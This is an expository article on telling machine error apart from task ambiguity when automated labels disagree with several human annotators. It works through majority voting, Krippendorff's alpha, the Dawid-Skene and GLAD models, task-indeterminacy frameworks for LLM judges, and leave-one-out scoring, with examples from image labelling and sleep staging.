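# Telling machine error from task ambiguity when automated labels disagree with several human annotators

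## What a disagreement between a machine and several people can mean

An automated labeller is a program that assigns labels to items. Some name the object in a photograph, some divide a night's brain recording into sleep stages, and some are language models that mark abusive social media posts. To test such a program, researchers usually have people label the same items. These annotators work independently and follow a codebook, the written instructions that define each label and explain how to apply it. The researchers then count every mismatch between the program's label and the human label as the program's error. This is correct if the human label is right. Often, though, several people have labelled each item and disagree among themselves, so a mismatch may come from an error by the program, an error by the annotators, or no error at all.

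*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) uses the question "Is there a dog in this image?" to illustrate how much a simple task can leave open. Suppose that five annotators and an automated labeller answer it for two photographs. The first shows a wolf, and three annotators answer no, while the other two and the labeller answer yes. The second shows a terrier, and all five annotators answer yes, while the labeller answers no. The usual scoring treats the answer most annotators chose as correct, so the labeller is charged with one error on each photograph. But a plain mistake is much more likely on the terrier, where no annotator agreed with the labeller, than on the wolf, where two did. The votes don't prove that the labeller made a mistake on the terrier, and it may still have made one on the wolf.

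### Five explanations for a mismatch

For the terrier the obvious explanation is machine error: nobody could defend "no dog" under any reasonable codebook.

Human error can also cause the disagreement. Suppose a codebook counts partly visible dogs, and an image shows a dog's hindquarters sticking out from behind a parked car. Five hurried annotators all answer no, while the labeller correctly outputs yes. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and reports interviews with ten researchers who had experience of labelling projects. The interviewees tended to attribute errors to tiredness and to shortcuts, such as judging a text's sentiment from its keywords. The same shortcuts come naturally to different readers, so annotators can unanimously give a wrong answer.

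Sometimes an item does not contain enough information to determine its label. A grainy night-time picture shows a four-legged animal that could be a dog or a fox, and looking more carefully will not settle which. Harvey and colleagues call this impossibility and distinguish it from ambiguity in the instructions. Text has the same problem. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examines 100 items from a task in which annotators name the relation between two passages that are not linked by a connecting word. Inherent ambiguity accounted for 31% of the annotations. Missing context caused further disagreement. For example, annotators could not determine the relationships between characters in a fragment of a novel.

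The wolf is a different case, because everybody can see what it is and only a rule for labeling it is missing. Pradhan and colleagues point out that the right rule depends on the purpose of the labels. A company training a self-driving car cares about animals that the car must avoid, while a shop building a product search may want toy dogs to count. Ambiguity in the codebook therefore appears only when particular items are labeled under particular instructions. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, note that the same text can be unambiguous under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another. One can tell an ambiguous item from an ambiguous codebook by asking what would resolve the disagreement. Another sentence in the codebook would settle how to label the wolf, but the night-time picture could be settled only by a better picture.

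The remaining possibility is difficulty, which means that one label is correct but hard to see or work out. Suppose the codebook excludes wolves, and the photograph shows not a wolf but an Alaskan malamute, a sled dog that looks rather like one. The photograph has enough detail to settle the question, but only somebody who knows where to look can use it. Three annotators take the animal for a wolf and answer no, two answer yes, and the labeller outputs yes, which gives the same record as the real wolf did.

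### Why difficulty passes for ambiguity

The votes on the wolf and the malamute are identical, but neither camp is wrong about the wolf, while three people are wrong about the malamute and the labeller is right. Pradhan and colleagues call an item difficult if a sufficiently expert annotator can handle it, and ambiguous if even the expert would be unsure what to do. A 3 to 2 split could mean either, so telling them apart takes such an expert or some other evidence.

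Difficult items do not reliably produce split votes. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) studies biomedical texts in which crowd workers marked descriptions of participants, interventions and outcomes. It defines a sentence's difficulty by how well the workers' labels matched a reference, which came from experts in the test data and from a predictive model in the training data. In the training data, the correlation between difficulty and agreement among workers was only 0.30 to 0.34. These figures partly reflect the model's mistakes, since it supplied the reference. A weak correlation is still to be expected, because five laypeople can all mistake a malamute for a wolf and so vote unanimously on a hard item.

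Formal treatments do not always separate ambiguity from difficulty. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling error into a part that belongs to the item, a part that reflects an annotator's stable tendencies, and a part that comes from passing circumstances. The item's part includes both ambiguity and difficulty.

### Values, habits and slips

A single round of labelling cannot distinguish an annotator's stable tendencies from passing circumstances. Chew and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who check the same factual claims twice. On the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, one person answers "true" both times and the other answers "false" both times, reflecting a lasting difference in medical expertise. On the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, one person answers "true" twice,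 while the other answers "true" and later "false", a change that tiredness or distraction would explain.

Annotators can keep disagreeing for reasons other than ignorance. When they label hate speech, they draw on their values, and someone who consistently marks a certain kind of joke as demeaning is not careless, even if colleagues often outvote them. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) analyses four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One chose "neither" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement), ranged only from 0.31 to 0.41. Slips do not easily explain preferences that run through a whole dataset, though a consistent labelling habit does not by itself show that an annotator's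 values are involved. In some tasks, who gives the label matters more than what the label is. Harvey and colleagues observe that if the aim is to collect human preferences, a machine's answer is the wrong kind of answer whatever its content.

The natural test is to ask the same person again, but researchers rarely do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics, reported such a check. The available checks show that people are only moderately consistent. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.673 between different annotators' scores for the same images. When six annotators repeated part of the task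 months later, their new scores had a correlation of 0.788 with their earlier ones. People are thus more consistent with themselves than with each other, but not by an overwhelming margin.

Careful annotators can change their answers too. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) reports that the annotator whose labels served as the reference relabelled 232 camera frames after three months and changed the exact label on 54% of them. But of the 161 frames this person graded for visibility both times, 94% stayed within one grade. The difficulty was in choosing between neighbouring grades, where the written rule separates "substantial cloud overlap" from "mostly or completely hidden". Because an annotator can fail a retest through either inattention or uncertainty about a blurry boundary, failing is less informative than passing. A dissent that the same person repeats months later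 is probably not a slip.

### What a majority vote discards

Majority voting works well when annotators make independent errors. If five annotators each get a yes-or-no item wrong one time in ten, the majority is wrong on fewer than one item in a hundred. If both labels are equally common, a 3 to 2 majority is wrong one time in ten and a 5 to 0 majority about once in 59,000. These figures all assume independence. Pradhan and colleagues warn that when annotators share a bias, combining their labels can amplify it, and five people with the same misreading will vote 5 to 0 for the wrong label.

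Even where the majority is right, the vote split disappears once a dataset stores only the majority label, so the wolf and the terrier become two entries of equal weight. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, add that people whose lived experience bears on a task, such as members of the community discussed in gang-related posts, are scarce on crowd-work platforms, so the others outvote them. They also point out that different annotators usually label different items, so one panel may find a phrase offensive while another panel sees the same phrase in another sentence and does not. The majority labels then contradict each other even though each annotator was consistent, and an automated labeller that treats the phrase the same way both times will disagree with one of them.

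Labels that lose a majority vote can still be compatible with the winning label. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which ten people describe a sound with keywords. Five write "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", one "echo" and one "loud". Majority voting keeps only "animal", so a program that output "dog barking" would be counted as wrong even though its label is more precise.

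The choice to keep or discard minority votes reflects one of two views of disagreement. On the older view, each item has one true label and disagreement is noise, so researchers take a vote, or estimate each annotator's reliability with a statistical model and weight the labels accordingly. The later view treats disagreement as information about the item, the instructions or the people. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in labelling, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. Part of the case for this view, recounted in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), is that disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings, so noise alone cannot explain it. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) conclude that evaluators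 should stop relying on a single correct label, and they reject proposals to test programs only on items where annotators agree. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) think the meaning of a disagreement depends on the task. A deviating answer is a mistake when people count how often a name occurs in a document, but when they judge whether language is sexist, some deviations will be slips and others may express a different belief.

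The evidence supports that mixed position. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic reasoning in online comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. At first, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where different answers were correct at the same time, the figure was at least 72% for every question. They called most of the remaining disagreements subjective, meaning that they accepted the other reading as valid but did not share it.

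### Krippendorff's alpha

To summarise agreement across a whole dataset, researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement between labels on the same item and D_e is the disagreement to expect if the labels had nothing to do with the items. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

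In Krippendorff's example, two observers sort ten items into 0 and 1 and agree on six, so D_o is 0.40. D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all twenty differ. The twenty labels comprise fourteen 0s and six 1s, so D_e is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095. It is this low because, with so many 0s, we would expect between five and six agreements in ten by chance.

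When a label is rare, alpha can fall to zero even though annotators almost always agree. Suppose five annotators check ten posts for threats and answer no every time, except that one annotator marks one post yes. Each post has ten pairs of annotators, and 96 of the 100 pairs agree, so D_o is 0.04. The 50 labels consist of 49 noes and one yes, so D_e is 2 × 49 × 1 / (50 × 49), which is also 0.04, and alpha is exactly 0. In the table below, there is still only one dissenting label, and only the frequency of yes changes.

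| Votes on the ten posts | Pairs that agree | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 9 unanimous no; 1 split 4 to 1 for no | 96% | 0.00 |
| 8 unanimous no; 1 unanimous yes; 1 split 4 to 1 for no | 96% | 0.81 |
| 5 unanimous no; 4 unanimous yes; 1 split 4 to 1 for no | 96% | 0.92 |

The alpha of zero is correct, but it does not show that the annotators were guessing. With only one yes in fifty labels, there is no evidence that they can recognise a threat when one occurs. If all five had marked one other post as a threat, alpha would have been 0.81.

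*RedactionBench* (2026) calculates alpha separately for passages that call for redaction and for harmless ones. One label dominates each group, so the disagreement expected by chance shrinks and alpha drops even where raw agreement is high. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models judge the safety of other models' answers in place of annotators. The study reports raw percentage agreement alongside alpha because in some settings nearly every judgment on refusal is "no".

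### Why one score cannot identify the cause

Accuracy and alpha each describe a whole dataset, and many different sets of mismatches can produce the same value. Suppose labellers A and B both score 90% accuracy by matching the majority label on 90 of 100 items. A's ten mismatches are all on unanimous items as plain as the terrier, while B's are all on items where the annotators split 3 to 2, like the wolf. A has probably made ten mistakes, and B may have made none.

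Comparing several agreement scores can hint at why annotators disagree. On the 676 camera frames with labels from two or more people in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, pairs of labels matched exactly 47% of the time and came within one class of each other 79% of the time. Together, these figures suggest that the boundaries between classes are blurry, which neither would suggest alone. Assuming that low agreement means bad work can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or items with too little information.

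High agreement can mislead as well, because annotators may all misunderstand a concept in the same way or follow a codebook that defines it badly. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by their violence and focused on getting annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A machine that put the two shows in different categories would have been scored as wrong against those labels.

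It also matters whether the disagreements are random or follow a pattern. Reidsma and Carletta show in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that if the disagreement looks like random noise, a machine-learning program can tolerate labels with a reliability far below 0.8. Many computational linguists have taken that figure as a guarantee that labels are fit for use. But if the disagreement follows a pattern, the program learns that pattern along with the real ones, and its measured performance overstates its true performance.

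## What statistical models can and cannot separate

A statistical model of labelling estimates how often each annotator errs, whereas accuracy and alpha give one score for a whole dataset. It does this from the full vote table, which records who gave which label to which item. The best-known such model comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates the error rates of people who compile patient records when the true answers are unknown.

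### How the Dawid and Skene model works

The model makes three assumptions. Every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Every annotator has an error table, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. An annotator might recognise 95% of dogs but also report a dog in 20% of the photographs that have none. Given the true label, annotators answer independently of one another. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this last assumption the key one, and describes the model as a simplified version of reality that has proved very useful.

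Anyone who knew the true labels could fill in the error tables by counting. Anyone who knew the error tables could work out which true label best explains the votes on an item. Since neither is known, Dawid and Skene start from a guess at one and alternate. For each possible true label k, they calculate

P(k | votes) ∝ π_k × θ_1 × θ_2 × θ_3 × …

where π_k is the share of all items whose true label is k, and each θ is the probability, taken from one annotator's error table, of the answer that annotator gave if k is true. They then recount the error tables using these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle. Statisticians call the procedure expectation maximisation, or EM, and Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

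Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each say whether twenty photographs contain a dog. The last row of the table is for a photograph of a wolf.

| Ana | Ben | Cleo | Photographs | Majority label | Probability of "yes" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 9 | yes | 1 |
| no | no | no | 2 | no | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 4 | no | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 4 | no | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | yes | 0.38 |

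The first guess uses the majority labels, which make ten photographs "yes" and ten "no". Ana and Ben answered yes on all ten "yes" photographs, and Cleo answered no on one, so Cleo misses 10% of dogs. On the ten "no" photographs, Cleo never answered yes, but Ana and Ben each did four times, so both report a dog in 40% of the photographs without one.

For the wolf photograph, the calculation gives 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05 if the true label is yes and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.08 if it is no. The probability of yes is 0.05 / 0.13, or 0.38, so the more likely answer is no, even though two of the three annotators said yes. Ana's and Ben's votes together count for less than Cleo's because they say yes so readily. In the next two rounds the probability drops to 0.16 and then 0.07, and it keeps falling towards zero. Under the final estimates, Cleo has made no errors, while Ana and Ben have each wrongly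 reported a dog in five of eleven photographs.

An error rate of exactly 0 is hard to believe when it is estimated from twenty photographs. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that EM often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, and prefer a Bayesian version with a weak prior that annotators are right about 60% of the time. They also count automated processes among the possible raters, so a researcher can enter an automated labeller as a fourth column beside Ana, Ben and Cleo and estimate its error rate without any reference labels.

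### With one true label, somebody has to be wrong

Suppose now that all nine contested photographs show wolves, foxes and other animals that the codebook does not mention. Ana and Ben counted some of them as dogs and Cleo counted none, and no answer broke a rule. The model still assigns ten errors, five to Ana and five to Ben, because it assumes that each photograph has one true label. Under that assumption, when two people give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, and the model only estimates who. An automated labeller that answered yes to the wolf would be right by majority vote and wrong by the model, and neither method can record that both answers are acceptable.

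The model's probabilities measure certainty about which label is true, not how ambiguous the item is, so an item near 0.5 is not necessarily ambiguous. The wolf's probability fell from 0.38 to nearly zero, though the photograph was just as ambiguous as before.

The independence assumption causes a different problem. If five laypeople all mistake a malamute for a wolf, the model counts their agreement as five separate pieces of evidence, because it assumes that only the true label can make annotators agree beyond chance. Mathematicians have proved that, under suitable conditions, the votes uniquely determine the error tables, but these proofs also assume independence, so they don't apply when annotators share a misreading.

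A later model called GLAD gives each item a difficulty of its own. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes the probability that an annotator labels an item correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × β))

where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time when β is 2, and 55% of the time when β is 0.1. At β = 0 everybody is guessing, however able. This helps with the malamute, because the more able annotators should be the ones who recognise it. For the wolf, able annotators split like everyone else, and the nearest GLAD can come to describing that is a photograph so hard that nobody does better than a coin toss. It still has one correct label. The extra flexibility also has a price: *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*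 (2021) notes that it is unclear whether votes determine the parameters of models with item difficulty at all.

Pullin and colleagues write that the aim is to estimate each item's true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". That condition limits the whole family of models.

### Allowing several correct answers

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, drop the assumption that each item has one true label. In their example, the task is to decide whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may answer no, knowing the word as a fond name for fans of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may answer yes, knowing it as a slur from the Second World War. Guerdan and colleagues call a task ambiguous when it gives too little information to single out one interpretation,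 and vague when it leaves unclear where to draw a line. Both count as ambiguity in the wider sense of having more than one defensible label, and both lead to what they call task indeterminacy.

The framework is a causal diagram that separates the task specification, the human rating, and the language model's response. The wording of the instructions determines a valid response set, which contains every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. For the Cheesehead sentence, the set is {yes, no}. A human rating depends on which interpretation the rater adopts and on any mistake the rater then makes. The language model responds to the same instructions. Standard scoring measures how often its response matches the combined human label, while Guerdan and colleagues define true performance as how often the response is in the valid response set.

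In tests on randomly generated data that follow the diagram, scoring against a single label underestimated true performance, and the gap grew with the share of indeterminate items. The size of the gap depends on the simulation, but its direction nearly follows from the definitions, because accepting more answers can only raise a score as long as the majority label is acceptable. When all the annotators make the same mistake and the machine copies it, scoring against a single label overestimates performance instead.

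Building the valid response set for every item takes a lot of work, so Guerdan and colleagues propose using partial knowledge to estimate a range for true performance. Suppose a labeller matches the majority label on 82 of 100 yes-or-no items. Twenty of the items are indeterminate, meaning both answers are valid, and the majority is right on the other 80. A researcher who knows only the number of indeterminate items can't tell how many of the 18 mismatches fall among them, so true performance could be anywhere from 82% to 100%. This is the idea behind their prevalence bound. If the researcher can also identify a group of 20 items as possibly indeterminate, and 10 of the mismatches are in that group, the range narrows to between 82% and 92%. They call this the partition bound.

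The narrower interval is only as reliable as the sorting of items into determinate and indeterminate. Guerdan and colleagues suggest ranking items by rater agreement and treating those below some threshold as indeterminate. Under that rule, a machine's error on the malamute would be excused because the people split on it too. The Cheesehead sentence would also count as determinate if all the raters were American.

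### What forced choices hide

A year later the group turned to language models that grade the output of other models, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, start from the fact that most rating tasks make people pick one answer even when they find two reasonable. They distinguish this forced choice from a response set, in which a rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. The votes that a researcher sees come out of three stages:

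votes = F × E × θ

Here θ is the distribution of response sets that raters would endorse after careful thought, E is a table of the errors they make in reporting those sets, and F is a table of how they choose when they must give a single answer.

Even if nobody makes errors, forced choices do not determine θ. Suppose 60% of raters answer yes and 40% answer no. It could be that 60% find only yes reasonable and 40% only no, or that 20% find only yes reasonable and the other 80% accept both answers and toss a coin. In the first case 60% of raters would accept a yes, and in the second all of them would. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many response-set distributions fit the same forced choices unless the task is fully specified, meaning that raters have instructions for what to do when several answers seem right. Adding a "maybe" option that raters must choose whenever they find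 both yes and no reasonable would fully specify this task.

Machines and people may settle the same doubt differently when they must pick one answer, which matters when choosing a judge. On a text-fluency task, Guerdan and colleagues estimated that language models that had picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. Two judges that would accept the same answers can therefore make different forced choices, and the one that breaks ties as people do will look more accurate.

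Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by comparing response sets. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets under a range of assumptions based on how much the language models themselves varied. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how much worse a poorly chosen judge could perform if people vary as much as these models do in how they resolve doubts. The statistical model also assumes that all raters torn between the same answers choose between them with the same probabilities, which would not hold for someone like Ana, who says yes whenever in doubt.

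### Four components of a human label

Response sets say little about why one particular person gave one particular answer. The measurement-error model that Chew and colleagues published in April 2026 is more detailed on this. Besides the three kinds of error that they distinguish when an item has a single truth, it lets each annotator have a truth of their own. They write the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t as

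Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

where μ_j is the reading of the item that annotators share, the other four terms are the sources of variation, and f is the process that turns them all into a label. Invented remarks, which two annotators each mark twice as offensive or not, show how the four differ.

| Component | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instance difficulty, β_j | The item is hard or unclear for everyone | "Oh, that's just perfect." Both annotators change their answer the second time. |
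| Annotator bias, ρ_i | A person's stable tendency across items | "Whatever you say, boss." Both find sarcasm offensive, but one misses it every time. |
| Situational noise, σ_ijt | Tiredness, distraction and other passing causes | "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." Neither finds it offensive, but one marks it so once. |
| Relational alignment, δ_ij | A lasting difference in how a person interprets this item, which some annotators may share | "You're being ridiculous." One always says offensive, the other never does, and both stand by it. |

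Only the last row describes two people who are both right, and the first still covers the wolf and the malamute alike.

Chew and colleagues tested the model on VariErr, a dataset of 500 items in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, then later judged whether each label and its written explanation made sense. They defined error in two ways. When an error meant departing from the consensus label, errors varied more between items than between annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale. When it meant that an annotator rejected their own earlier answer, almost all the variation was between annotators, with a standard deviation of 1.19, compared with 0.05 between items. The effect of ambiguity also depended on the definition. On ambiguous items, the odds that annotators would depart from the consensus were nine times higher, but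 the odds that they would reject their own answer were about a third lower.

Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they look. An item counted as ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so departures from the consensus would be expected to cluster on ambiguous items. The model estimates situational noise from two "trials", which are two rules for scoring the same answer, one of which takes the explanation into account. Because the estimate does not come from people labelling the same item twice, it does not measure effects such as tiredness.

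Their diagnostic asks whether a task behaves as if it had one truth or several. It models the probability that judge k accepts the label that annotator i gave to item j:

logit P(accept) = a + labeller_i + judge_k + item_j + pair_ik

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, a is a constant, and the pair term measures whether two people accept each other's labels more or less often than their general habits would predict. If the item term varies far more than the others, some items confuse everyone, and it is reasonable to assume each item has one correct label. Disagreement depends more on who the labellers are and which readings they share if the labeller and pair terms vary far more than the item term.

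On VariErr, the variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having individual truths. The result looks more mixed by their own criterion, because the labeller and pair variances are both much smaller than the item variance. The judge variance is the largest, and a judge can reject many labels just by being strict about explanations. The pair variance does support their conclusion, but with only four people it is estimated from sixteen combinations. They acknowledge that two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, and they describe the diagnostic as evidence of differing interpretations, not proof.

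### Two histories for one vote table

None of these models can identify the cause of a disagreement from votes alone. In a hypothetical example, five annotators label whether each of 1,000 photographs contains a dog.

In one scenario, 500 photographs plainly contain a dog and 500 plainly do not. The annotators are in a hurry, and each gives the wrong answer one time in five, at random.

In the other version, the annotators make no mistakes, but the codebook doesn't settle how to label any of the photographs. One shows a statue of a dog, another a wolf, and another a dog on a television screen. For half the photographs, each annotator has an 80% chance of answering yes, and for the other half a 20% chance. Each photograph is ambiguous in a different way, so how an annotator reads one does not predict how they will read the next.

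Both versions lead us to expect the same votes:

| Yes votes out of five | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 164 | 208 | 128 | 128 | 208 | 164 |

Recording who cast each vote does not help, because every pattern of individual answers has the same probability in both versions. Given enough photographs, the Dawid and Skene model would estimate a 20% error rate for each annotator in both, even though nobody made an error in the second. Hiring more annotators does not help either. With 500 of them, a typical photograph would split them about 400 to 100 whether they were careless or the codebook didn't cover the case.

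Yet whether a machine's label counts as an error depends on which version is true. Suppose an automated labeller answers no where the people voted 4 to 1 for yes. The labeller is wrong with a probability of 98% if the annotators were hurried, but its answer is as defensible as theirs if they were careful. In the second version, even the 328 unanimous photographs can't show whether the labeller is wrong, because each poses an open question that five people happened to answer the same way.

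Real vote tables are seldom this uninformative. If Ana dissents on every photograph, the cause probably lies with Ana, and if all the dissent falls on thirty photographs, the cause probably has something to do with them. A vote table can therefore show where disagreement sits, but it can't show whether those thirty photographs are of malamutes or wolves, because either would attract dissent.

### Extra data that break the tie

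The simplest remedy is to have the same people label some photographs again after they have forgotten their first answers. A hurried annotator gives the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a careful annotator who keeps to one interpretation gives the same answer every time. Two different annotators agree 68% of the time in both cases. If people agree with themselves more often than with each other, that suggests they interpret the task differently, and the size of the gap indicates how much. If there is no gap, they may be making mistakes or, as with "Oh, that's just perfect," they may be undecided.

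A few photographs that nobody could dispute, such as the terrier, help distinguish hurried annotators from careful ones in that case. Hurried annotators would mislabel about a fifth of these photographs, while careful annotators would label them all correctly, however undecided they were about the statue and the wolf.

Repeat labels from the machine are also useful. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that language models used as judges are inconsistent with themselves, so a mismatch with the human label may disappear when the same model labels the item again. A mismatch that persists is not a random fluctuation, but it may still be an error, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

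A retest does not separate difficulty from ambiguity, because people can repeat mistakes too. Someone who takes the malamute for a wolf will probably do so again next month. Asking annotators for every label that could apply works better. If the animal is a wolf and the codebook doesn't say whether wolves count, a careful annotator can mark both yes and no. If it is the malamute and the codebook excludes wolves, annotators who mistake it for a wolf mark only no, and those who recognise it mark only yes. Not every annotator has to answer the extra question for every item. In the experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, 100 ratings collected in both formats were enough to correct the forced choices almost as well as full knowledge of how raters choose.

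But response sets can also fail to separate ambiguity from error. An American who has never heard of the Dutch slur will mark only "no" for the Cheesehead sentence, and a Dutch reader who has never heard of the Green Bay Packers will mark only "yes". Their answers look just like those on the malamute, where one side is mistaken, so we need the annotators' reasons to tell the two cases apart.

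## Counting how many annotators side with the machine

Collecting annotators' reasons and repeat labels costs money, and most datasets contain neither. Researchers who have only the votes can still group the mismatches by how the annotators split, then compare the machine with a typical annotator in each group.

Suppose five annotators and an automated labeller answer a yes-or-no question about 100 items, and the labeller disagrees with the majority label on 20 of them. The table also shows how many disagreements we would expect if we drew one of the five annotators at random for each item. The votes split 3 to 2 on 30 items. Two of the five annotators disagree with the majority on each of these, so we would expect a random annotator to disagree on two fifths of them, or 12.

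| Vote split | Items | Labeller departs | Random annotator departs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 30 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 to 0 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 16 | 4 |

Under the usual scoring, the automated labeller makes 20 errors. Counting how many annotators agree with it leaves only four errors above the human rate, three of them on items where the annotators were unanimous.

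Equal rates don't show that any particular mismatch came from ambiguity. All 12 mismatches on the 3 to 2 items could be labeller errors unrelated to the annotators' doubts. Those items are a weak test of the labeller's quality in any case, since a coin would depart from the majority on about 15 of the 30. The 50 unanimous items give a much clearer result, because a coin would depart on about 25 and the labeller departed on three. With counts this small, though, one extra mismatch in twenty is not meaningful, and three in fifty is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere between about 1% and 17%.

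A breakdown by vote split is easy to misread without comparable figures for human annotators. AJMC, a health-care journal, reports on a model that detects arousals, or brief awakenings, in sleep recordings that ten people had also scored. Of the arousals that the model missed, 89.1% were ones that only a minority of the ten had marked, which the report describes as a sign that the model fails where people are unsure too. But almost any decent detector would produce a similar figure if most of the arousals marked by at least one person were marked by only a minority. The comparison with people is more informative. Against the majority of the ten, the model's F1 score, which falls with both misses and false detections, was 0.74, and the median for the human scorers was 0.73.

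### Leaving the annotator out of the vote

The human column in the table makes the annotators look better than it should, because each of them helped choose the label they are scored against and the labeller did not. Their score on unanimous items is zero by definition, since an item with one dissenting annotator would be in the 4 to 1 row. When the labeller alone dissents, the item stays in the unanimous row and counts against the labeller.

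The remedy is to remove one annotator, take the majority of the other four, and score both the removed annotator and the labeller against that majority. Repeating this for each of the five annotators and averaging the scores changes the result for the same 100 items.

| Votes of the other four | Items | Removed annotator departs | Labeller departs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 to 1 | 28 | 12 | 8.8 |
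| 2 to 2 | 18 | no majority | no majority |

The top row contains the 50 items on which everyone agreed, plus the 4 to 1 items on which the removed annotator was the dissenter. The five annotators had 20 lone dissents, or four each on average, so a person disagrees with four agreeing colleagues on an average of 4 of 54 items. The labeller does so on three of the unanimous items and, on average, one more. Where the other four annotators have a majority, the removed annotator disagrees with it on 16 of 82 items and the labeller on about 13. By this measure the labeller does slightly better than a person, whereas before it seemed to make four more mistakes.

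The three unanimous items are still the best places to look for machine errors, but they no longer show that the machine errs more often than people do.

*Neural network analysis of sleep stages enables efficient diagnosis of narcolepsy* (Stephansen and colleagues, 2017) reports both a "biased" majority, which includes the person under test, and an "unbiased" one, which leaves that person out. Removing a voter can create ties, as it does on 18 items here, so the researcher needs a rule for handling them. Stephansen and colleagues count a tied item equally towards each of the tied labels. Other researchers settle ties by using the label from whichever annotator agrees best with the group, which favours machines and people whose habits resemble that annotator's.

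### How sleep technologists split

These counts suit sleep research well because several groups have had many people score the same nights. A technologist divides a recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone into 30-second epochs and assigns each epoch to one of five stages: wake, REM sleep, or one of three increasingly deep stages of non-REM sleep (N1, N2 and N3). The codebook is a manual from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM).

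*SLEEPYLAND* (2025) describes one such collection, with recordings from 25 healthy people and 55 patients with sleep apnoea, each scored by five experienced technologists from different centres. *Personalized Scorer Modeling* (2026) counts the technologists' votes, which split as follows for the healthy people.

| Technologists in agreement | All 24,662 epochs | The 1,505 N1 epochs |
|---|---|---|
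| 5 | 59% | 12% |
| 4 | 23% | 28% |
| 3 | 15% | 45% |

These shares imply that a randomly chosen technologist would disagree with the majority on at least 11% of all epochs and at least 24% of N1 epochs. An automated labeller that disagrees with the majority on a quarter of N1 epochs is therefore roughly at the human rate, but disagreeing on a quarter of all epochs would be about twice the human rate.

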